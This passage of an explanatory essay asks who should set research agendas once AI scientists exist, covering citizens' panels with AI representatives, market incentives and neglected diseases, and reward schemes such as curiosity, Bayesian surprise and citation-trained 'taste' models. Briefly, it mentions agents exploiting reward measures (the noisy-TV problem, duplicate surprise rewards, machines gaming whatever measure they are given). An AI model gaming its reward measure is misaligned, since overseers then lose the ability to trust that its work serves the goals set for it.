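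This penalty is modest, at about 15% of a standard deviation, and the discussions were hypothetical. People who had used the Habermas Machine were more positive, so experience may help, but people have to decide whether to join before they have any. The penalty was concentrated among those who saw more risk or less benefit in AI, and it mostly disappeared among enthusiasts. A panel on what AI scientists should study would be badly skewed if the people most worried about AI declined to join. An organizer could reduce this risk by using AI for the literature search and leaving the discussion to human facilitators.

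### Agents that stand in for citizens

A more radical proposal is to let an AI agent attend in a person's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, much like setting a small research agenda. Each person tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

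Participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI decided. They considered the first two methods about equally fair. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

People seem fairly comfortable being represented by an agent, at least in an experiment with nothing at stake. But the study compared this only with joining a discussion in which everyone else was an AI. When asked which they would prefer, participants split evenly between having an agent and talking to other humans.

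Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences as numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. None of these factors depends on how much someone needs the research. A patient group that could afford a better model and knew how to instruct it might get a larger share of the budget than one with a more serious disease.

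The organizers could fix some of this by giving everyone the same model, a message limit and a random place in the speaking order. They would also have to make sure the agents argued. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity.

Agents might be most useful between panel meetings. If an AI scientist proposed moving money from one priority to another, the panel members' agents could give a provisional answer the same day, and the members could overturn it at their next meeting. This would work much less well for people who had never joined the panel, because no agent would have interviewed them and they wouldn't be at the meeting to correct mistakes about their views.

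## Should the market decide?

Under market pull, investors steer research according to what they expect buyers to pay for the results. Unlike a citizens' panel, this doesn't require someone to organize it or a funder who will listen.

### The case for market pull

The argument for letting the market decide starts with prices, which reflect scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. As the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945, if tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. Similarly, truckers, drone makers and people with solar panels want different things from a battery, and a battery company can estimate what each improvement is worth from what they already pay.

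Research seems to follow demand. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested this on the American drug industry. They used changes in the age of the population, which alter the potential market for a type of drug regardless of what laboratories can invent. Comparing sales with inventions would have been little help, because a good new drug creates its own sales. When the potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs grew by about 5%.

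In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response of about 0.25%. They counted only new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient new to the market. This may explain some of the gap, since a variant of an old drug is easier to produce than a new molecule. The two estimates differ twentyfold, too much to base a budget on, but both studies found that bigger markets attract more new drugs.

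Investors also lose their own money when they back a useless proposal, whereas a grant reviewer who gives one a high score loses nothing. Investors who choose badly have less to invest next time, so over the years more of the money should end up with people who choose well. Because the money is theirs, investors also have some right to choose what it funds, much like the hobbyist who studies yeast in the evenings.

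Finally, the market can fund an idea without a committee's agreement. An inventor with a strange idea has to convince only one investor, whereas a grant panel will probably mark the idea down for being too novel. How much this helps depends on whether lone enthusiasts choose well. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, choosing papers with one keen supporter worked no better than a lottery, though those reviewers weren't risking their own money.

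### What prices leave out

In the late 1990s, doctors treating sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is almost always fatal without treatment, still relied on an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a safer drug, eflornithine, had stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable, according to *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026). Production resumed a few years later, after doctors had campaigned for it and another company had put the drug in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair.

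The prices accurately reflected that people in rich countries would pay more for smoother skin than Congolese villagers could pay to stay alive. But a price depends on both how much people want something and how much money they have, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the price alone. Investors also lose nothing by ignoring sleeping sickness, so the market doesn't penalize them as it would for a bad investment in batteries.

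Sleeping sickness now has a much better treatment, a single dose of tablets called acoziborole, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered in June 2026. The drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), one of about a dozen non-profit partnerships that work on drugs that companies have no commercial reason to develop. Without such partnerships, DNDi says, neglected tropical diseases "very rarely attract private pharmaceutical research investment".

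GHTC's *Neglected tropical diseases* reports that these diseases affect about a billion people, but WHO's *Global Observatory on Health R&D* reports that fewer than 0.5% of health products are for neglected tropical diseases. Many of these people have mild infections, and cheap drugs already exist for several of the diseases, so the right share isn't obvious, but it is hard to believe that it's so low.

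The best funding figures come from G-FINDER, an annual survey that covers a wider group of diseases, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that research on them received $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Governments paid 63% and philanthropists about 22% ($929 million), so companies paid roughly 15%. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money aimed at particular diseases, while trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) reports that even tuberculosis research got only $806 million, although countries had agreed to a target of $5 billion a year.

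Private companies increased their spending on dengue drugs. Impact Global Health attributes this to climate change, which has made a previously overlooked disease seem a much nearer threat. Dengue had been making people ill in poor countries for decades, but companies' interest grew when people with more money began to worry about it.

Donors aren't very dependable either. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that funding for neglected diseases fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third annual fall in a row. The Gates Foundation cut its grants to the non-profit partnerships by nearly a quarter that year, and DNDi cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. Anderson reports that a senior German research official at a summit in Berlin called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that even good ones could no longer count on funding. Relying on donors instead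 of buyers therefore still leaves some research neglected, though voters can at least complain about the part that governments control.

### Knowledge that nobody can sell

Companies also have little reason to produce knowledge that others can use for free. When the Chalmers robots found that arginine didn't help yeast survive lithium, the result could have saved another laboratory from running the same test, but a company would gain nothing by telling its rivals. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the returns to society from American companies' research were at least twice the returns to the companies.

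Patents let inventors charge for some of this knowledge, but only for what someone can own. A company can patent a molecule, but it can't easily make money from showing that breathing exercises help people with asthma. This probably explains much of the gap Crowe and colleagues found in Britain between what companies test, mostly drugs, and what patients and clinicians want tested.

An AI scientist may make discoveries harder to own. American courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, so a company might be unable to patent a molecule that its AI discovered with no significant human contribution. Companies would then have a reason to keep a person involved, or to keep the discovery secret.

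Patents also favor quick results. In the United States, a patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a molecule, long before they can sell it. A company that spends five years on testing gets about 15 years of protected sales, while one that spends 18 years gets about two.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) investigated whether companies avoid slow research. They studied cancer because regulators usually want proof that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes longest to show in patients who would live for years anyway. For example, one trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread took three years, and another in men with localized prostate cancer took 18. A company funded the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the long one.

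Budish and colleagues matched a registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients. Each group had one type of cancer, in most cases at a particular stage. The totals by stage show the pattern:

| Aim of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | about 50% | 10,404 |
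| Treat localized cancer | about 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. This might be because early cancers offer researchers fewer promising ideas, or because their patients want new drugs less. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, where regulators accept measures such as blood counts as early evidence that a drug works, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. Among these cancers, higher survival wasn't associated with fewer trials, which suggests that the long wait for trial results discourages research.

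But any sensible funder would prefer an answer sooner, so this doesn't show that the market gets the balance wrong. The comparison between funders is better evidence. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and the public paid for essentially all of them. All six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied either on publicly funded trials or on a substitute measure that made the trials shorter.

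About half the trials in the registry had no sponsor listed, and a count of trials doesn't reflect their size. The results also show that public funders avoid slow trials, though less strongly. Budish and colleagues estimate, roughly by their own account, that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. That figure includes years that faster trials would save whoever funded them, so it doesn't measure the harm of leaving research to the market.

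They also couldn't tell how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from companies' general impatience. One of their proposals is to start the period of protection when a drug reaches the market. An American law from 2010 partly does this by giving some biological drugs 12 years of protection from approval. If impatience is the main cause, changing the start date will help less than paying for the slow trials directly.

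### Paying for results

Governments and charities can also create demand where patients have little money. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets their standards. The best-known example began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying poor countries vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers got extra money for early doses and in return accepted a cap on later prices.

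Economists who had helped develop the idea reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But two of the three vaccines were already close to approval in 2009, so the commitment probably did more to build factories and lower prices than to change what scientists investigated. Its success isn't good evidence that the same method would produce a vaccine nobody yet knows how to make. PATH nonetheless recommends that African governments use advance commitments, and they could combine their orders to guarantee a larger market.

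Priority review vouchers reward drug development without requiring the government to buy anything. Since 2007, a company that wins American approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease can receive a voucher that cuts the review of another drug from about ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Selling a very popular drug four months earlier is so valuable that one buyer paid $350 million for a voucher from a similar program for rare childhood diseases.

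Vouchers have had mixed results. An Australian non-profit used the prospect of a voucher to raise money from investors, which helped it finish developing moxidectin, a drug for river blindness. But a company received a voucher for miltefosine, which doctors in India had been using since 2002, and sold the voucher for $125 million. American government auditors reported in 2020 that the few studies of vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies they interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, though only one called them pivotal.

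A prize can leave the choice of method entirely to the competitors. In 2014, the organizers of Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors avoid unnecessary antibiotics. The winner, chosen ten years later, was a test for urinary infections that shows within 45 minutes which antibiotic should work. Competitors had to fund most of their work from other sources, so a prize of this size suits a diagnostic test much better than a drug that needs expensive trials.

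All three methods still need a committee, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Somebody outside the market has to put a disease such as river blindness on the voucher list, choose the vaccine or set the terms of the prize. The market can then be very useful for finding a way to reach that goal, and investors still lose money if they back a bad approach.

### Would cheap research help small markets?

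AI scientists could lower the cost of discovery enough to make neglected research profitable in markets that were already nearly worth serving. Suppose a drug for a parasitic disease would earn $120 million over its lifetime, but would cost $50 million to discover and another $100 million to test in people, so no company wants it. If an AI scientist cut the cost of discovery to $5 million, the drug would make a profit of $15 million. But a drug that would earn only $60 million would lose money even if discovery were free, because the trials alone would cost $100 million.

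Even a project that would make a $15 million profit may wait a long time if the owner's computers and robots are fully booked. The owner will probably use them for whatever earns the most per hour, which is more likely to be an obesity drug. Computers that can search for drugs can also write software, so research on the parasite has to compete with customers outside science too. Building more machines would help, and profits on obesity drugs should fall as rivals enter the market. A charity could also be the highest bidder, or someone could subsidize the work.

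AI science companies' statements about their work fit this second prediction better. Isomorphic Labs, which has the same parent company as Google DeepMind, has focused its own drug programs on cancer and immune diseases. Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to build AI scientists with their own laboratories, began by looking for better superconductors and helping a chip manufacturer whose chips were overheating.

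Some evidence supports the more hopeful prediction. In late 2025, the company Edison Scientific began selling runs of its AI scientist, Kosmos, for $200 each, which even a small patients' charity could afford. Recursion, an American company that combines AI with automated laboratories, has worked on several rare inherited diseases. When it shortened its list of drugs in 2025, it kept one for a condition that causes hundreds of polyps in the bowel. But a disease with few patients can still be a large market, because insurers in rich countries will pay very high prices for drugs for rare diseases, and American law gives these drugs seven years of exclusivity after approval.

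Research on diseases of poor countries has depended more on public money and donations. University researchers used Eve, the robot that the Chalmers team later adapted, to search for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Google DeepMind has worked with DNDi on two neglected parasitic diseases. The company has also helped put predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins online, a resource that King counts among the most visible successes of AI in science. But it released the trained model for AlphaFold 3, a later version of the prediction software, only for non-commercial use.

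Company announcements are a poor sample of companies' projects, since companies choose which ones to publicize and may keep the most valuable ones secret. A count of the hours their machines spend on each disease or material would be much better evidence.

Cheaper discovery may also do little for patients if nobody pays for clinical trials. PATH reports that many candidate products for neglected diseases are reaching this expensive stage just as donors are cutting back. An AI scientist might find a dozen promising drugs for trachoma in a month, but they would add to the candidates that already lack money for trials.

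## By what standard could an AI choose its own questions?

An AI scientist that chose its own questions would need some way to rank them. Scientists, patients and investors have their own reasons to prefer one question to another, but an AI ranks questions by what its developers reward or by preferences it picked up in training. Developers have tried rewarding AI systems for learning something, for changing their answers after an experiment, and for predicting which papers other scientists will cite. A computer can calculate all of these rewards without asking anyone what they need, which is convenient but also causes most of the problems with them.

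### Rewarding a machine for learning

Computer scientists have been trying to build artificial curiosity since about 1990. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), co-written by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the field, traces the history. In the early versions, an agent predicted the result of each action and earned a reward when it was wrong, so it sought out whatever it couldn't yet predict.

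An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static. It can never predict the next pattern of dots, so it keeps earning rewards even though there is nothing to learn. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress instead, the rate at which the agent's errors shrink.

Suppose an agent can watch a clock, a television showing static or a swinging pendulum, and tries to predict what it will see next. After an hour, its error rate is still 0% for the clock and 50% for the television, but has fallen from 40% to 25% for the pendulum. An agent rewarded for its errors would choose the television, while one rewarded for learning progress would choose the pendulum, the only one it had improved at predicting, and would move on once it could predict the swing.

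Schmidhuber later described learning progress as a kind of compression. The agent earns a reward when it finds a shorter way to record everything it has observed. A thousand sightings of a planet take up much less room once someone has worked out its orbit. In an extension called PowerPlay, the agent also invents its own problems.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) discusses curiosity rewards, which can work well. Agents with such rewards have learned to play many video games without using the games' own scores. But game designers usually put something new around each corner, and nature isn't arranged that way. If an agent is getting better at predicting a tumor and a pendulum equally fast, a reward for learning progress gives it no reason to prefer the tumor.

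An agent rewarded for learning progress also favors whatever it can learn quickly. A question like the one behind the 18-year prostate cancer trial would offer almost no reward per hour, so the agent might avoid it for much the same reason that drug companies did.

### Drawing goals from a menu

Some agents set their own goals and then learn to reach them. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built one called CARL, which they describe in *The Artificial Experimentalist*. It experiments on Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells. A fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell based on the cells around it. Some starting patterns turn into "solitons", small blobs that hold together and often glide across the grid like microbes.

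At the start of each training episode, CARL draws a random goal, which consists of a total amount of "mass" to keep on the grid, a penalty for each intervention, and the rule that the world will follow. On each of its 150 turns, CARL can add mass to a small patch, remove some, or do nothing. It loses reward for missing the target and for intervening, so the solution that earns the most reward is often a pattern that maintains itself.

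To see whether CARL had made a soliton, the researchers left the grid alone for another 5,000 steps. CARL often produced solitons, especially when the target was moderate. When the target was high, it sometimes made several whose combined mass was about right. The reward did not explicitly include solitons, though the researchers had designed it with them in mind. They also trained a second agent to steer solitons, and people used it to guide solitons through mazes.

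This is a good demonstration that an agent can learn to experiment without instructions for each experiment, but CARL has little control over its agenda. People set the range of masses and prices and selected 85 rules by hand, all known to support solitons. CARL chooses its goals roughly at random within these limits.

### Rewarding surprise

AutoDiscovery has more freedom to choose its questions because it writes its own hypotheses. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave it a dataset and no research question. Its agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data, check the work and interpret the results. People still choose the dataset, much as Fujimura chose a broad area and left the question to the agent.

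The system chooses what to pursue using Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much evidence changes an observer's beliefs. Here the observer is the language model, and its "belief" in a hypothesis is how often it answers "true" when repeatedly prompted about whether the hypothesis holds. The software measures this belief first with only the hypothesis in the prompt, and again after adding the experiment's results.

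The software turns these answers into a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. It starts with Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Each "true" adds one to the first number and each "false" adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain fish grows faster in colder lakes. Before the experiment, the software queries the model ten times and gets "true" twice and "false" eight times, which gives Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. It then queries the model ten more times with the results included, and gets "true" nine times and "false" once. Adding these answers to the earlier ones gives Beta(12, 10), with a mean of about 0.55.

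Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second curve to the first, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is about 2.43 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only if the mean crosses one half, which means the model now leans the other way. The reward for the search is then 1, however large the divergence, and otherwise 0.

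This rule has some odd effects, as a few more cases with ten answers show:

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 4.71 | 0 |

In the last case, the model goes from answering "false" every time to answering "true" nine times out of ten. This is by far the biggest change in the table, but it gets no reward, because the old answers count as much as the new ones and keep the mean below one half. Under these formulas, if the model never answers "true" before the experiment, it has to answer "true" every time afterward to earn the reward. The system therefore has the least incentive to overturn the model's firmest beliefs, which may be the ones most worth overturning.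 Giving the later answers more weight would be an easy fix.

### Searching for more surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis builds on an earlier one, and the model writes it after reading the experiments and results along that branch. The system has to choose between continuing a branch that has produced surprises and trying one it has explored less.

It does this with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use. Each branch is scored by its average reward plus a bonus for being underexplored. The bonus is C√(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant that people set. Suppose the parent has had 25 visits and C is 1. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97, and a branch with one surprise in four visits scores 0.25 +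 1.27 = 1.52. The system tries the second branch next, even though the first has the higher average reward. It also lets a hypothesis have more offshoots only as its visits increase, which keeps the search from narrowing to one idea too early.

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioral science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. Every method was searching for the same kind of surprise, so these results are evidence that the tree search works well, not that surprise is a good goal.

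In a separate test, people with graduate degrees in science or engineering rated more than 500 hypotheses and found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising too. When the researchers instead rewarded the search for hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, people found only 11–21% of those hypotheses surprising. Repeatedly asking the model what is true therefore seems to predict what will surprise people much better than asking it for those judgments.

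### What is a surprise worth?

The same people also rated how useful the hypotheses were. AutoDiscovery averaged 0.79 out of 1, and the other rewards averaged between 0.78 and 0.80. AutoDiscovery therefore did no better on usefulness, though it did much better on surprise. Ratings of interest hardly differed either. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that usefulness and interest are too subjective to guide a search. They may be right, but the ratings also fit the simpler explanation that a hypothesis can be more surprising without being more useful.

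If a hospital gave AutoDiscovery its records, the system might find in one experiment that patients with longer surnames miss more appointments on Tuesdays, and in another that patients who were already taking a cheap blood pressure drug survived sepsis more often. If the model answered "true" twice before each experiment and nine times after, both findings would score 2.43 nats. The formula does not include how many people have sepsis or what a doctor could do with the finding.

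Whether a finding is surprising also depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. These tests used GPT-4o, and the search aimed to extend that model's knowledge, on the assumption that models' knowledge would soon approach that of humans. A third of the findings that counted as surprising for GPT-4o did not surprise the human raters. A system that relied on a model with little knowledge of a field could keep producing "surprising" findings that any specialist would recognize from a textbook.

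Some surprises will also be flukes. If someone tests 500 relationships that don't exist and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 25 of them will look real. A model wouldn't have expected these results, so a search for surprise will tend to collect them. When two people checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset, they judged about 98% to be valid and correctly carried out. That is reassuring about the code, but a valid test can still give a misleading answer. The best check would be to repeat the surprising experiments on new data.

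Surprise could still reasonably be one part of a standard. Agarwal and colleagues chose it partly because Feng Shi and James Evans had found in 2023 that improbable combinations of ideas often have a high scientific impact. A hospital could decide to focus on sepsis and then let AutoDiscovery look for surprises about it. The hospital would then have judged what was significant, and the system would be doing something it is fairly good at.

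### Is this curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that agents built on language models explore "stochastically" rather than curiously, by drawing different outputs from a model that stays the same. Such an agent can respond to the result of an experiment, but the result doesn't change how its model turns text into predictions.

They think an agent should have to meet four conditions before anyone calls it curious. It must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions using what it observes, choose actions according to how much it expects to learn, and keep the improvement after the original observations have left its context window. Such an agent is curious about a domain that someone else picked. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also choose what to investigate.

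Their example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic agent generates many varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. It then updates the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

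By these conditions, AutoDiscovery seems only partly curious. It uses its record of surprises to decide where to look next. But when the software asks for the model's first answers about a hypothesis, the prompt includes nothing about earlier experiments. The model could therefore be just as wrong about the 400th hypothesis as it would have been at the start. The system can also earn a reward twice for the same finding in different words, because it removes duplicates only after the search ends.

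Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model can in effect learn from the text in its prompt without any change to its internal settings. If it can, some existing agents are closer to curiosity than they appear. The question is partly one of definition, but it matters in practice because an agent that doesn't learn will waste instrument time on things it has already found out. Even an agent that met all five conditions might spend that time on trivial questions about surnames and Tuesdays, because it could choose a target that matters to no one.

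### Learning taste from citations

Another way to give an AI a sense of what matters is to train it on research that scientists valued in the past. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measures impact by a paper's expected total citations.

A model called Scientific Judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The Judge read their titles and abstracts and received a reward whenever it picked the more cited paper. A second model, Scientific Thinker, read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The Judge compared each idea with all the others, and the Thinker's reward for an idea was the share of comparisons it won.

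One version of the Judge picked the right paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A choice counted only if the Judge repeated it with the papers in the opposite order, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training data. However, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the original test without this training, so a strong enough model may already have most of the skill. Ideas from the trained Thinker also beat those from the untrained versions on predicted impact, but that is what the training had rewarded.

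These results show that a model can predict attention quite well. In one published example, the Judge compared a paper on a method for training language models with one on generating practice questions for them. It correctly picked the training method, and the reason it gave was that such methods stay relevant for longer in a fast-moving field. That would be useful to a researcher who wanted to be cited.

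Citations might be a poor standard for someone who wanted to prevent blindness. Few scientists work on trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, so even an excellent paper about it will get few citations. A model that learned from citations would probably steer an AI scientist toward busier subjects, where its papers would add to the citations that the next model learns from. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) adds that citations take years to build up, and that earlier research found they reflect visibility, prestige and connections more than quality.

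Other standards have the same weakness. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers on seven measures and suggests that automated research systems could use the result to prioritize ideas. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and the journal's prestige 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how large and international the team is, which puts a lone mathematician at a disadvantage.

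Past attention also influences how much the other measures, including novelty and disruptiveness, count towards the score. Gao and colleagues weighted each measure by how well it predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers. They then applied the same weights to medicine and finance, which makes scores easy to compare across fields, but there is little reason to think that good judgment in medicine depends on the same qualities as popularity in quantum physics.

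Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' publication decisions instead. They tested them on management research proposals sorted into four levels of quality. Eleven leading models without this training did barely better than chance, and the trained models did better. Journal decisions come sooner than citations and reflect the views of people who have read the paper. But journals can choose only among the papers submitted to them, so a model trained on their decisions learns nothing about research that nobody did.

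### Do models choose what researchers would choose?

The results are less encouraging when models have to propose research themselves. In *IDEATASTE*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the published literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. The agents used six models and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in 2026. They also compared the human papers with each other to see how much overlap to expect.

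The agents' choice of literature matched the human papers only about 26% as well as the human papers matched each other, and their ideas matched only 18% as well. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches. Neither more background information nor up to 17 times as many agents closed the gap.

When the agents were free to choose a topic within their area, they also tended to choose alike, which is the same problem that copies of one scientist would have. In machine-learning systems, agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% for the variety of their ideas, while the human papers scored 85%. When the researchers assigned topics and let the agents see one another's work, the score rose to 53%, still well below the human papers.

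IdeaTaste rewards agents for agreeing with what researchers did next, so an agent that spotted an important question everyone else had missed would lose points. To test this objection, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the lowest ratings, which suggests that most of them were weaker. The experts could have the same blind spots as their field, but it is unlikely that most of the ideas they rated lowest were good ones the field had overlooked.

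*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognize good proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on the better proposal 60% of the time. Another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

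Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested had scores that could plausibly have come from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near 50%, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, so the test is weak evidence of which model has the best judgment. Still, such capable models showed strikingly little sign of agreeing with safety researchers about what to work on.

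The test has its own problems. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% standard applies to the easier cases. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models did somewhat better when the two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on those comparisons. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

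It's also unclear whether an AI should always agree with researchers. Trehan and Chopra tested eight models on 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine-learning projects. In each pair, one step came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the authors' step both times in 45–67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' step 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so their score isn't comparable.

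Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct. They were more interested in the pairs where models consistently preferred the alternative, as at least four of the eight models did in 24 of the 80 pairs. Several of these shared preferences favored making a method work at a larger scale or in more settings over developing it further or applying it. That could be good judgment or just a habit the models picked up from machine-learning papers. Either way, an agenda set by several companies' models together would probably lean the same way.

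### Aims that don't depend on being human

Krenn and Champion think the underlying problem is philosophical. Nobody can build a machine that seeks interesting or surprising results without saying what those words mean, so they propose a new field, the philosophy of autonomous science. They want it to define concepts such as understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty in ways that a computer can calculate and that apply equally to people and machines.

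Krenn's work shows why this might be useful. Around 2019, he wanted AI to help physicists understand quantum experiments but couldn't say what understanding was. The philosopher Henk de Regt had proposed that scientists understand something when they can see what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculations. Krenn and his collaborators used this idea to build Theseus, a program that simplifies its designs until people can see why they work and reuse the principle elsewhere.

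Precise definitions also separate kinds of surprise that ordinary language doesn't distinguish. Besides Bayesian surprise, computer scientists use Shannon's surprisal, which measures how unlikely an observation was. Any particular pattern of static on a television is extremely unlikely, so its surprisal is very high. But once an agent knows the screen shows random noise, another pattern won't change its beliefs, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Krenn and Champion don't think either measure captures what scientists feel when they are surprised. A study of more than 200 scientists found that their surprise often includes a sense of beauty.

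Interest is even harder to define. Psychologists often say that people find something interesting if it is new and complex but they still feel they could understand it. Krenn's group asked more than 100 research leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated research ideas. The group now has more than 4,000 ratings and still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

The best example of a computable standard in Krenn and Champion's essay comes from cooking. In 2013, IBM researchers built Chef Watson to invent recipes that were new and good to eat. It measured novelty by Bayesian surprise, meaning how much a dish would change the overall pattern of known recipes. It predicted whether the dish would taste good from the chemistry of the ingredients and people's ratings of how pleasant they were. Chefs confirmed that many of the recipes were new and pleasant.

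The formula for surprise would work for any observer, but the other half of the standard had to come from people, because a recipe that nobody enjoys is a failure however original it is. Similarly, a definition of surprise that doesn't depend on human psychology could help an AI scientist search well for a snakebite or leukemia treatment, but the reason to search is that people need the treatment. An aim with no human element seems more plausible in pure mathematics, where the answer may not need to be useful to anyone.

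Krenn and Champion also worry that machines will learn to game whatever measure people give them, or leave whole areas of science unexplored because of hidden biases in the machines' design. They expect humans to set the "grand directions" and decide how to divide resources even if artificial scientists succeed. They don't suggest that better definitions would let people hand over the whole agenda.

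## Should an AI be allowed to choose?

Krenn and Champion would leave the grand directions to people, but there are three main arguments for giving an AI some of that choice. It could spend time on questions that nobody values yet. It might avoid the fixed goals that can lead a search into a dead end. And it might be better than funders at predicting what people value.

### Exploring without asking what matters

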